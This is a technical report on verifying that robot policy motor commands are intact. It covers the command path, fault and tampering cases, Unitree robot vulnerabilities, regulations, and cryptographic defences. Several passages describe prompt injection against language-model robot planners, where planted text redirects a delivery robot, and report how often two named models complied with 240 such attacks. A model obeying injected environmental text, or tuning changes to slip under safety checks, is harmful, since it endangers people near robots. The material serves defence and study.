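# Action-space integrity for robot policies: verifying that motor commands have not been tampered with or corrupted

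## How a policy's output becomes motion, and what "intact" can mean

A robot policy is the part of a robot's software that uses sensor readings to choose the next movement. A learned policy is a model trained to map observations, and often an instruction, to robot actions. One prominent kind, the vision-language-action model (VLA), takes camera images and a text instruction such as "put the cup in the basket" and outputs robot actions.

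A policy outputs an action as a short list of numbers. These numbers pass through unit conversions, a network, a controller and drive electronics before they become current in the motor. Any stage of this command path can change the numbers, through a fault or deliberate tampering. Action-space integrity concerns whether the numbers are still the right ones when they reach the motors. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, calls what happens along this path "largely unstudied". Integrity is difficult to verify partly because "right" has several meanings here, and a check for one can be useless for another.

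### The command path

A common format for a robot arm has seven numbers per action: three move the hand, three turn it, and one opens or closes the gripper. The model does not emit these in centimetres. Before training, engineers rescale each dimension of the training data so that all of them cover a similar range, and at run time software has to reverse the rescaling. In the version that Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, analyses, each converted number is

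a = q01 + z × (q99 − q01)

where z is the model's output, and q01 and q99 are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that dimension in a particular dataset. If the percentiles are −2 cm and +2 cm, an output of 0.75 means a movement of 1 cm. If they are −4 cm and +4 cm, the same output means 2 cm. The open-source model OpenVLA and the π series of VLAs both use percentile statistics, according to *FAN* (2026), a paper on adapting such models to new tasks.

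The percentiles are stored in a metadata record outside the network's weights, and a configuration key selects the record. To test the effect of a wrong key, Tai took recorded demonstrations from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, normalised them with the correct statistics, decoded them with those of a sibling dataset, and replayed them from the same starting states. On one group of tasks, success fell from 28 of 28 to 2 of 28. Moving the statistics only a quarter of the way towards the wrong ones made 11 of the 28 fail. The replays ran without a learned policy, and a live one might recover some of the loss by observing the scene and correcting the motion. Still, comparing the weights, the prompt or the model's raw output would not have distinguished the successful runs from the failed ones.

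Some controllers then rescale again. *Composite Controllers*, a documentation page for the robot simulator robosuite, gives an example configuration that clips each pose number to the range −1 to +1 and maps that range to ±5 cm of movement or ±0.5 radians of rotation. Under this configuration, 0.20 means 1 cm of movement.

Many policies predict an action chunk, a sequence of future actions that the robot executes, wholly or in part, before the policy processes a new observation. *vla.cpp* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs eleven different VLAs on a server, which sends each chunk to a client program that controls the robot. On a UR10e, an industrial arm, the client executed 25 actions at 20 per second, and the arm then stood still until the next chunk arrived. The round trip for a chunk took between 0.11 and 3.65 seconds depending on the computer, so the overall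 rate ranged from 17.7 actions per second on the fastest computer to 5.0 on the slowest.

The policy gets no new image during the 1.25 seconds those 25 actions take to run. This delay reduces success even when every number is intact. In simulation, with a policy that predicts 50 actions at a time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded 49 successes in 50 episodes when the robot executed 16 actions before the policy got a new image, and 19 in 50 when it executed all 50. If a command goes wrong early in a chunk, the policy can't correct for it until the chunk ends.

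If the action specifies a pose for the hand, software must then compute joint angles that achieve it, a step called inverse kinematics. The solution depends on the arm's current posture, so the same seven numbers produce different joint commands at different moments. In some postures the calculation also becomes numerically unstable. Policies that output joint angles directly skip this step.

The joint targets then go to a servo loop, which measures each joint, compares it with its target and computes a torque. A standard form is proportional-derivative control:

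τ = k_p (q_d − q) − k_d q̇

Here q_d is the target angle, q the measured angle and q̇ the measured speed. The gain k_p sets how hard the motor pulls towards the target, and k_d how strongly it damps the motion. On a humanoid robot, *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) computes the target by multiplying the policy's output by a joint-specific constant and adding the result to a fixed default pose. The constants used at this stage can therefore also be wrong.

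Servo loops run much faster than policies. *JAEGER* (2025), another paper on humanoids, reports a policy running at 50 Hz that feeds a low-level interface running at 500 Hz. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* specifies 1,000 commands per second over Ethernet for the company's research arm. These commands can be joint torques, joint positions, joint velocities, hand poses or hand velocities.

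The last stage is the motor drive, which regulates the current that produces torque. *AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that throws and catches baseballs. Its drives receive commands 1,000 times a second, its position and velocity loops run at 4 kHz, and its current loop runs at 16 kHz. If a policy issued 20 actions a second through drives like these, there would be 50 bus messages, 200 position updates and 800 current updates between one action and the next. This robot's bus messages carry the target position, target velocity, an extra torque term and the gains, so someone who changed only a gain would still change the motion.

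### Absolute and relative actions

An absolute action gives a target, such as joint 3 at 0.80 radians, while a relative action, or delta, gives a change from some reference. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in more than 13,000 trials on real arms and found that deltas consistently gave better results when implemented well. But deltas also make a policy more sensitive to delay, noise and tracking error.

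How errors behave depends on the reference. With chunk-wise deltas, every entry is an offset from the robot's state s at the start of the chunk, so the k-th target is

s + z_k

With step-wise deltas, every entry is an offset from the target just before it, so the k-th target is

s + z_1 + z_2 + … + z_k

If somebody adds 1 mm to each entry of a 50-action chunk, every target is 1 mm off under the chunk-wise convention. Under the step-wise convention the error grows by 1 mm with each action, so the hand finishes 50 mm from where it should be, which is enough to miss a cup. The numbers alone don't show which convention applies. More generally, Feng and colleagues prove that step-wise decoding of a chunk of k actions can multiply an error's Euclidean norm over the whole chunk by about (2k + 1)/π, which is roughly 32 for a chunk of 50, whereas chunk-wise deltas and absolute actions leave it unchanged.

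Another arrangement adds each delta to the position measured at that moment. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) does this on a real robot, and it is also the default in robosuite. Constant errors add up here as well, because the position measured at the tenth step contains the previous nine errors.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. A steady error of 1 mm per step in one direction puts the hand 50 mm off after 50 steps. Independent errors of about 1 mm, as likely to be positive as negative, partly cancel and typically leave it about 7 mm off (the square root of 50). A limit on the size of each step would miss both, since 1 mm is a fiftieth of the 5 cm that the robosuite example allows per action. To detect the drift, a check has to keep a running total and have a reference to compare it with.

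### Four properties under one name

In computer security, integrity usually means that nobody has altered the data, but work on robots uses the word more broadly. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) include the integrity of the whole perception, reasoning and control pipeline among their security objectives. In *TAT*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues propose "Trajectory Integrity", a new property for industrial arms. They argue that existing remote attestation, by which a device proves to a distant party how its software ran, checks the flow of control or data inside the program but not what the arm physically does. At least four properties need separate names.

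A command is authentic if it is the one the authorised source issued, unaltered and fresh. Freshness rules out replay. A recording of yesterday's command to close the gripper matches the original bit for bit, but replaying it today can crush an object that is now in the gripper.

Admissibility means that a command keeps the robot within stated physical and safety limits. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* publishes such limits for the Franka Research 3 arm. The first joint must stay within about ±2.90 radians and move slower than 2.62 radians per second, with further limits on acceleration and on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A violation aborts the motion. At 1,000 commands a second, the speed limit allows a change of about 0.0026 radians per command. If a policy's own output makes the joint target jump by 0.05 radians between two commands,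 the implied speed is 50 radians per second, so the command is inadmissible even though it is authentic. An intruder who smoothly shifts the target 2 cm to the left stays within every published limit. A constraint layer, a component that alters or blocks commands to enforce stated limits, would let the intruder's command through unless one of its limits excluded that position.

Physical consistency holds when commands, measured motion and sensor readings all fit one physical model of the robot. A detector usually tests this through a residual, the difference between what the model predicts and what the sensors measure. Consistency fails if a drive belt slips and the hand lags behind an authentic, admissible command, but it holds if the arm follows a forged target.

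Task correctness means that the command serves what was asked in the actual scene. The same command to close the gripper is correct at the cup and wrong 10 cm above it. Gupta makes the general point that correctness depends on the action, observation and instruction together, so a monitor that reads only actions can miss a smooth, valid trajectory towards the wrong object. A command can also be task-correct when other properties fail. A forged command that puts the hand 3 mm off may still pick up the cup, and moving to the cup at 4 metres per second would serve the request but exceed the Franka arm's limit of 3.

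### Corruption, tampering and the place where it happens

Corruption is unintentional. Electrical noise flips a bit, or a rounding difference selects the wrong entry in a table. Nguyen and colleagues found a rounding fault in SmolVLA, a small VLA. Its vision encoder turns the coordinates of image patches into whole-number indices, and computing the coordinates at a different numerical precision pushed some of them into the neighbouring index. The resulting error was concentrated in the gripper number and was large enough to reverse the command. On one simulated task, the robot succeeded in 2 of 10 episodes, and in 9 of 10 after the researchers matched the precision to the original. Accidental faults can be systematic, as Tai's wrong key would be, since it distorts every action in the same way.

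Someone who tampers with a command can choose the change with the check in mind. If the limit is 5 cm per action, the attacker can send 4.9 cm. If an alarm responds to sudden jumps, the attacker can move the target gradually. A detector's record against random faults is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect an attacker who has studied it.

It also matters which part of the system the attacker interferes with. Nagaraja and colleagues model a ground robot that receives plans from a language model in the cloud through a nearby server. An attacker on the wireless link can alter commands on their way to the robot. An attacker with physical access to the robot can insert hardware between a camera and the onboard computer, and a malicious user can type a deceptive instruction. Only the first attacker needs to alter a command, since the other two leave the command path alone and cause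 the planning software to issue a bad command itself. UC Santa Cruz (2026) reports an even simpler attack, in which misleading text placed in the robot's surroundings hijacks its decisions.

Authenticating commands does not protect against attacks on a policy's inputs. A policy that reads a misleading sign is still the authorised source, and its output arrives unaltered and fresh. Commands from a policy whose weights someone has modified also pass authentication, unless a separate check covers the weights. In the architecture that Nagaraja and colleagues analyse, no independent component checks whether a plan makes sense before the plan is sent to the actuators.

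### The gap between check and use

A check can only detect changes made to a command before the check runs. Security engineers call the resulting weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, in which a program verifies a value, the value changes, and the program then uses the changed version. A command path has many such gaps because almost every stage rewrites the command as part of its normal work.

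A hash can confirm the policy's weights at start-up, but it doesn't check the later conversion to physical units, where the metadata key is one possible source of error. Tai concludes that verification should cover everything that determines the physical action: the weights, the image processing, the action format, the conversion statistics and the controller's conventions. Before the robot moves, Tai's proposed verifier decodes a set of sample actions with both the intended and the installed statistics and reports how much the results differ. This checks the conversion stage but not the hardware after it.

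Safety code can itself push a valid action out of bounds. Gupta's monitoring tool clips each action to its position bounds, limits the speed, and then clips to the bounds again, because the speed limit can move the action back outside them. Suppose the upper bound is 100, the robot starts at 110, and the policy outputs 95. That action is within bounds, but a speed limit of 5 per step changes it to 105, which is not. Clipping again gives 100, a step of 10, which breaks the speed limit. When the two limits conflict, only the one applied last holds.

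Legitimate changes to a command after the check make its integrity even harder to verify. The Franka Robotics controller accepts a trajectory that meets its strict conditions, then adjusts it to meet a further set of recommended ones, so the arm follows the commanded path exactly only if the path already satisfied both. A later comparison between command and motion therefore has to allow for legitimate adjustments, and it will miss any tampering or corruption small enough to fall within that tolerance.

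Moving the check closer to the motor shrinks the gap between them, but it also removes information that some checks need. The current loop receives a torque demand with no image or instruction to judge it by. An attacker who alters commands after the last software check avoids that check, and experimenters have done this on a surgical robot.

### One command, altered four ways

Take an arm reaching for a cup, with the robosuite scaling and a gripper for which −1 means open and +1 means closed. The policy issues

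[0.20, 0, −0.40, 0, 0, 0.10, −1]

which means 1 cm forward, 2 cm down, a turn of 0.05 radians and the gripper open. The policy's computer signs the seven numbers. The controller verifies the signature and rejects any number outside ±1. A detector compares the measured motion with the command as it entered the drive stage. The task check in the last column is an ideal one, with full access to the scene and the instruction. The table treats each check as if it were the only one in place.

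| Alteration | Authenticity | Admissibility | Physical consistency | Task correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before signing, a misplaced decimal point turns −0.40 into −4.0 | Missed: the signature covers the wrong number | Caught: outside ±1 | Missed: the arm follows the clipped value, 5 cm down | Caught, if 5 cm is too far for the cup |
| On the network, an intruder turns 0.20 into 0.24, which adds 2 mm | Caught | Missed | Missed: the arm does what it received | Missed in one action; 25 such actions add up to 5 cm |
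| Before signing, a rounding fault turns the gripper's −1 into +1 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught: the gripper closes short of the cup |
| After the controller's checks, an altered scale factor in the drive makes 0.20 act as 0.60, so the hand moves 3 cm instead of 1 | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the position readings are genuine | Caught, if the extra 2 cm endangers the grasp |

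## What deployed robots, published code and regulations show

The table above assumes that each check is installed. Published code, disclosed security flaws and regulations give some evidence of whether robots actually have these checks. This evidence can show that a particular product lacked a particular check, but it is little use for judging products that nobody outside the company has examined.

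### Checks in published policy code

Labs often publish a policy together with scripts for running it, and users build on those scripts. Gupta made three claims about such code in May 2026:

- OpenVLA's deployment script sends raw outputs to the motors without checking their bounds.
- π0, an early model in the π series, streams its actions over a network connection without validating them.
- LeRobot, an open-source robotics library from the company Hugging Face, includes a component that enforces bounds, but users can easily leave it out.

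All three claims come from one sentence in the paper's introduction, which cites the models' papers and the LeRobot repository but no particular file or version. The claim about OpenVLA also omits the user-written program between the model and the robot. The deployment script, as released in 2024, is a small web server that receives an image and an instruction and returns an action to that program, which passes it to the robot. The script doesn't check the action, but the user's program or the robot's controller might. A Franka arm, for example, would still abort a motion that broke its limits.

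OpenVLA's output format also limits its actions. The model picks each number from a fixed set of values that span the 1st to 99th percentiles of the training data, so a check that used the same percentiles would never fire. If someone had loaded the wrong percentiles, as in Tai's experiment, the check would be wrong in the same way as the action.

The server released for π0 doesn't validate actions, but at least one client did. In 2025, the developers' example program for DROID, a research setup built around a Franka arm, clipped every number in an action to the range −1 to +1 before passing it on.

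LeRobot has a component that keeps the robot hand's target position inside a box and raises an error if the target jumps too far in one step. It works only if the user adds it to the chain of processing steps. In 2025, the library's driver for the SO-100, a cheap hobby arm, also had a limit on jumps, but it was off by default. A user could therefore run a policy without any of these checks.

Developers have a reason to leave such limits off, because a badly chosen limit interferes with good actions. Gupta reports that a commonly used speed limit clips a significant fraction of the actions in expert demonstrations. It's unclear how much research code reveals about commercial robots, since a company that builds on one of these scripts can add checks without publishing them.

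### The Unitree G1 disclosures

The best-documented failures in a commercial product concern the G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two flaws in the G1 EDU, a separate model in the G1 line. Each gives an attacker root access (full administrative control) to the robot's "Locomotion PC". According to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a Russian report on the disclosure, this computer controls the motors, the camera and the speaker.

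An attacker can exploit one flaw from the robot's local network and begin exploiting the other from Bluetooth range. Spain's national cybersecurity agency rates the severity of the network flaw at 8.7 out of 10 in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026). It gives the Bluetooth flaw 7.7 in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), which classifies it as missing authentication for a critical function. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of security flaws.)

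Both records list all firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. Laflamme gives a narrower range, from 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. Хакер reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots.

Unitree fixed part of the problem before the disclosure. The Bluetooth attack had relied on a Unitree cloud service that gave a robot's key to any logged-in account, and in July 2026 the company made the service check that the account owned the robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), published on 28 August, found no guidance from Unitree that named a fixed firmware version. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), published on 4 December, says that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme had not tested the fix.

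In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) quotes Laflamme's list of what an attacker could do with this access, including tampering with the robot's movement logic, replacing its onboard AI models and disabling collision detection. Laflamme demonstrated control of the computer and presented these as possible consequences.

If the list is right, many of the checks in the previous section's table would fail together. An attacker who controls the Locomotion PC controls the authorised source of motor commands, so a valid signature from that computer wouldn't show that a command is legitimate. The attacker can also switch off any limit enforced by software on the same computer. Only checks on hardware the attacker hasn't reached, such as limits inside the motor drives, would still work.

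In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a similar flaw in the Bluetooth interface that Unitree robots use for Wi-Fi setup. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* lists two four-legged robots, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1, as affected. All four run firmware from a common codebase, as INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) notes, so they shared the flaw. An infected robot could also take over others within Bluetooth range. Laflamme showed the same kind of spread in 2026, though only between two robots in one room.

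Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues audited the G1 at about the same time, in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025). According to Piacente's summary in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (2026), the team found that the robot sent status data to outside servers every five minutes without telling its operator. They also found that it relied on static keys, so an attack that worked on one robot could work on others. A key shared across many robots is weak authentication for commands because it can't prove which machine or person sent them.

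Accounts of Unitree's response differ. According to Piacente, the company stopped replying to the audit team after an initial exchange. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) reports that on 29 September 2025 the company said publicly that it had fixed most of the reported problems. Laflamme praised its handling of the 2026 flaws. But fixing individual flaws did not remove the general weakness. In a talk for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, another team, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao, described how a flaw in Unitree's cloud service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

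The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-27509* states that several firmware versions of the Go2 had no authentication or authorisation in DDS, the messaging system that connects programs on the robot. A program that receives a command over such a system can't tell who sent it. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes firmware updates that an outsider could alter and a Unitree robot would still accept. The attacker could then change the software that produces or checks commands without altering the commands themselves.

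### Other robots, and the problem of counting

Ghost Robotics, a US company, has had similar flaws in its Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control system without logging in, steer the robot and trigger its emergency stop. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE's advisory listed no fix.

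Each Shark robot vacuum held a digital certificate that identified it to a cloud service, but the certificate's permissions were too broad. A researcher took the certificate from one vacuum and used it to command another. The cloud service could verify that the certificate was genuine, but the researcher had no right to command the second vacuum. A system that verifies identity therefore also needs a rule about who may command which robot. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the permissions in July 2026.

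On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a database of security vulnerabilities. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 255 of the database's records concern robots. Of these, an attacker could exploit 167 (65%) over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 (50%), compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 (32%) could seriously affect physical safety.

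These are percentages of published flaws, so they don't show what share of robots is vulnerable. They also depend on which robots researchers choose to examine. A $20,000 humanoid that many labs own is easier to take apart than a machine leased to a few factories. A robot with no published flaws may be secure, or researchers may not have examined it.

The disclosures don't establish how often tampering happens either. They come from people searching for flaws, and none documents a malicious attacker altering the motor commands of a robot at work. Such attacks may be rare, but they could also be hard to recognise. In the architecture that Nagaraja and colleagues analyse, no component keeps signed, tamper-evident logs of plans, commands or sensor data, so if an accident happened, investigators could not determine whether the cause was the operator's instruction, the language model's plan or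 interference on the network.

### Where threat models and surveys locate the attacks

A threat model is a systematic list of what could go wrong in a design. For their ground robot, Nagaraja and colleagues examine six places where data cross into or out of a protected part of the system:

- between the user and the nearby server that manages the robot
- between that server and the language model in the cloud
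- from an external camera to the server
- between the planning system and outside services such as maps
- between the server and the robot, over a wireless link
- between the robot and its physical surroundings

An attacker could jam the wireless link as well as alter or replay commands on it. If the robot has no fail-safe, jamming could leave it repeating its last action indefinitely. The robot also sends its reports back over this link. If an attacker changes "obstacle avoidance failed" to "succeeded", the server may plan its next commands using the wrong position for the robot.

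The analysis treats the robot as a single block, so it does not separately examine the links that carry motor commands from the onboard computer to the controller and the drives. It also excludes threats that require existing privileged access, which the G1 flaws provide. The analysis is based on a diagram of the system, so the attacks have not yet been tested on a physical robot.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research literature up to 15 August 2026. It covers 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, each labelled with the parts of the system it involves. A record can have several labels, so the columns below add up to more than these totals.

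| Part of the system | Attacks (of 58) | Defences (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Action interface: code, tool calls, action numbers and chunks | 29 | 46 |
| Middleware, network and external services | 6 | 2 |
| Execution control: trajectories, actuator commands, stopping | 5 | 18 |

In most of the 29 recorded attacks on the action interface and the five on execution control, nobody alters the command after the policy has issued it. Every one of these records also lists another part of the system, usually one further upstream. For example, someone poisons the training data or puts a printed patch in front of the camera, and the policy then outputs a bad action.

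Only six of the 58 records involve the middleware or network that carries messages between the parts of the system. Two describe an attacker who sits between two parties and interferes with their messages, and two concern weaknesses in the security features of ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. The other two start elsewhere, one with a backdoor in a language model and the other with text or signals injected through the robot's sensors. So at most six records, and more plausibly four, involve an attack on the link itself.

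Defence research is just as uneven, with 46 of the 61 defences covering the action interface and two covering middleware. Many of the 46 check whether an action is dangerous, which can work without establishing where the action came from. Of the two middleware defences, one verifies the structure of a model's output and the other uses a neural network to detect interference with a military ground robot's communications.

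This gap is partly due to how Liu and colleagues chose papers for their survey. They focus on robots controlled by large AI models and include conventional robot security only where it bears directly on those systems, which accounts for just five of the attack records. They also warn that the number of papers measures researchers' attention, not the risk in practice. For example, missing logins and excessive permissions make up a small part of the survey, but in the disclosures they gave researchers control of real products.

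### What laws and standards require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Under its section "Protection against corruption", connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, legitimate or not. A separate section requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to cause a hazardous situation.

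How much of the command path the law covers depends on what counts as critical. Tai's percentile record seems to qualify if a wrong value could make an arm hit someone. But a manufacturer might argue that a separate safety controller limits the arm's speed and force whatever the policy outputs, so neither the policy nor its conversion statistics are critical. On that reading, the law would cover the safety controller but not a corrupted command that stays within those limits. Such a command could still ruin a product or spill a chemical.

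The EU's Cyber Resilience Act addresses commands more explicitly. It requires most products with software and a data connection to protect the integrity of data, commands, programs and configuration against changes the user hasn't authorised, and to report corruption. The main obligations generally apply to products that reach the market from 11 December 2027. The Act excludes medical devices, so it won't cover surgical robots. It also excludes free software published outside any commercial activity, which probably describes much research code for learned policies. However, a company that builds this code into a robot it sells is responsible for the finished product.

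The Act may eventually provide some of the missing data on how often attacks occur. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to notify authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, must use these notifications to report on trends every two years, but the reports would still omit attacks that nobody notices.

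The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, added requirements on cybersecurity where it affects safety. The standard doesn't apply to consumer, medical or military robots. Much of it concerns safety functions, such as stopping the robot or monitoring its speed, and how reliable they must be. A common requirement, known as performance level d, allows between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million. These rates describe random hardware failures, so they don't apply to attacks, which may cause a failure on the first attempt.

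IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, defines four security levels, from protection against casual or accidental violations at level 1 to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources at level 4. Part 3-3, which sets requirements for whole systems, includes two that are relevant to motor commands. A system must protect the integrity of the information it transmits, and it must validate the syntax and content of any input that directly affects the control system's actions.

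Validating the content can be as simple as rejecting 140% for a valve that opens between 0 and 100%. With a learned policy, seven numbers within their ranges may still send the hand to the wrong object, and the standard gives no method for detecting that. The requirement on transmission is more concrete, but Part 3-3 requires cryptographic integrity protection only from level 3 upwards. A robot system can therefore meet level 1 or 2 of this requirement with an ordinary error-detecting code, which detects corruption from electrical noise but not tampering by an attacker who recalculates the code after changing the command.

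## What checksums, signatures and attestation prove

Anyone can recalculate an ordinary error-detecting code, so it doesn't stop an attacker from changing a command. Cryptographic methods add a secret key to the calculation, so they can show that a command came from someone who holds the key, that nobody altered it on the way and, with some extra work, that it is recent. Engineers can apply similar methods to the mission behind a command and to the software that computed it.

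### Checks against random faults

The cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is a common error-detecting code. The sender treats the message as one long binary number, performs a special kind of division on it and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the remainders differ. If noise scrambles a message completely, a 32-bit CRC still matches by chance about once in 4.3 billion times. At 1,000 scrambled messages a second, the receiver would accept one about every 50 days.

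A CRC doesn't detect lost messages, or intact ones that arrive late or more than once. Industrial safety protocols therefore add a sequence number, which reveals lost, repeated and reordered messages. They also add a watchdog timer, which stops the machine if no valid message arrives in time. The timer's setting determines how far the robot can move without valid commands. At its speed limit of 2.62 radians per second, the first joint of a Franka arm turns about 0.05 radians in 20 milliseconds, which would move a hand 80 cm from that joint about 4 cm.

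Engineers call the network between the two ends a "black channel" because the safety protocol doesn't assume the network is reliable. They still assume something about its errors, usually that each bit flips independently with some probability. *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (2022) argues that a modern protocol has to handle a bit error probability of 0.5, at which the received bits are pure noise. One reason is encryption, since a single damaged bit can scramble a whole block when the receiver decrypts it.

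None of these checks protects against deliberate changes, so a machine may also need a cryptographic check. The wireless emergency stop in *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024) uses a protocol that protects its safety data with a CRC and a message authentication code.

### Message authentication codes

A message authentication code (MAC) is similar to a checksum, but computing it requires a secret key. The sender and receiver share the key K, and the sender attaches a tag t to each message m. One widely used method, HMAC, computes the tag as

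t = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

H is a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a fixed-length number. The symbol ‖ joins two bit strings, ⊕ combines them bit by bit, and opad and ipad are fixed public constants.

Cryptographers define the security of a MAC through a game. An attacker without the key may obtain tags for any messages they choose, and wins by producing a valid tag for a different message. With a good MAC and a tag of n bits, the chance of winning within q attempts is at most about

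q / 2ⁿ + ε

where ε is the chance of breaking the underlying hash function, which cryptographers believe to be negligible for the functions in current use. An attacker who tried 1,000 tags a second for ten years against a 128-bit tag would have a chance of about 1 in 10²⁷.

This guarantee covers only the bits in m. If m contains just the seven numbers of an action, an attacker can record it and send it to another arm that uses the same key. A well-designed message therefore also names the sender and the intended robot, and includes a counter and a timestamp. The receiver then works through these steps:

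1. Look up the key for the named sender.
2. Recompute the tag over the whole message, and discard the message if the tags differ.
3. Check that the message names this robot and that the sender may command it.
4. Check that the counter is higher than the last one accepted.
5. Check that the timestamp is recent enough.
6. Store the new counter and pass the action to the controller.

The counter blocks replay only if the receiver keeps its value across restarts. If a robot restarts with its counter at zero and the same key, old messages become valid again. A counter also doesn't detect delay. An attacker who delays every message by half a second but keeps them in order leaves the counter sequence intact, while the arm follows commands based on an outdated view of the scene. The timestamp reveals the delay, provided the sender's and receiver's clocks agree.

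Anyone who can verify a MAC can also forge one, because both tasks use the same key. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the sender signs with a private key and receivers verify with a public key that can't produce signatures. Signatures take more computation than MACs, so many systems use them only at the start of a session, to establish identity and agree on a shared key, and then protect each message with a MAC.

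### ROS 2 and the 1 ms control loop

ROS 2 can do this through DDS Security, a set of extensions to its messaging system. Each program receives a certificate and a signed list of the data it may publish or read. The programs authenticate each other, agree on keys and attach tags to their messages, with or without encryption. These features are off by default and have had flaws. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026), a survey, cites a 2022 paper titled "On the (in)security of secure ROS 2" and a 2024 formal analysis of DDS Security.

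A controller that expects 1,000 commands a second has 1 ms for each. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) measured ROS 2 latency over a million samples and found that DDS Security combined with a virtual private network (an encrypted tunnel) raised the mean to about 4.19 times the unprotected value. At that ratio, a message that takes 0.1 ms unprotected would take 0.42 ms and arrive in time, but one that takes 0.3 ms would take 1.26 ms and arrive too late. The mean is also a poor guide to the slowest messages, and a few late ones can be enough to make a controller stop.

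Robot commands are short, which makes the relative overhead of securing them high. In tests of a medical monitoring system, *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) found that security added a fixed overhead per message, so the relative slowdown was largest for small messages and clearly visible at 32 bytes. A robot command made up of seven 32-bit numbers takes up 28 bytes.

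Protecting several messages together reduces the overhead per message. But if a controller sends a command every millisecond, collecting ten of them delays the first by 9 ms. An action chunk avoids this delay because the policy produces all its actions at once, and one tag can cover the whole chunk. Authentication therefore adds little overhead between the policy and the controller. It's much harder to fit into the link between the controller and the motor drives, where new messages have to arrive every millisecond.

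### Signed missions

Authenticating motor commands does not protect the instruction that led to them. Suppose a user sends a delivery robot to Room 101, and the robot's camera then captures a sign saying that all deliveries now go to Room 103. If a language model plans the route, it may follow the sign. The new route can be safe, so a safety check alone wouldn't stop the robot.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes that the user sign the mission itself. The signed record specifies the robot, the allowed actions, objects and regions, numerical limits, an expiry time and a nonce (a value used only once). Software converts each step of the language model's plan into a standard form, which two gates then check. The authorisation gate verifies the signature, confirms that the mission is still active and meant for this robot, and compares every field of the step with the signed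 record. The safety gate checks whether the step is physically safe, and the robot acts only if both gates accept it. Text from a camera can influence the plan but can't change the mission, so the authorisation gate would reject Room 103 unless the user signed an update.

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker's chance of getting an unauthorised step past the authorisation gate is no greater than the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of finding two missions with the same hash. The proof assumes that the gate's code correctly compares a step with the mission, that the conversion to standard form is faithful, and that the robot knows where it is. It also assumes that nobody injects commands after the gates, so it does not cover most of the command path. Protection against replay depends on a stored list of finished missions, and restoring an old backup of the list would reactivate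 any missions finished since that backup.

To test the system, Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 attacks on two language models. The models' compliance varied widely:

| Model | Fixed attack texts | Attack texts that adapted to the model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

The models proposed 109 unauthorised steps, and the gate rejected every one. This is good evidence that the code works as designed, but it doesn't show how often attacks would succeed in practice, since a program that compares "Room 103" with "Room 101" will reject the mismatch every time. The more serious risk is a badly written mission. In an early run, the mission allowed the robot to return to base but didn't require its battery to be low, so the gate accepted a return that the operator hadn't intended. The evidence on false rejections is thin because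 the hand-built test suite included only seven legitimate actions, all of which the system accepted. Chepuri and Srivastava have not yet run the system with ROS 2 or a robot simulator.

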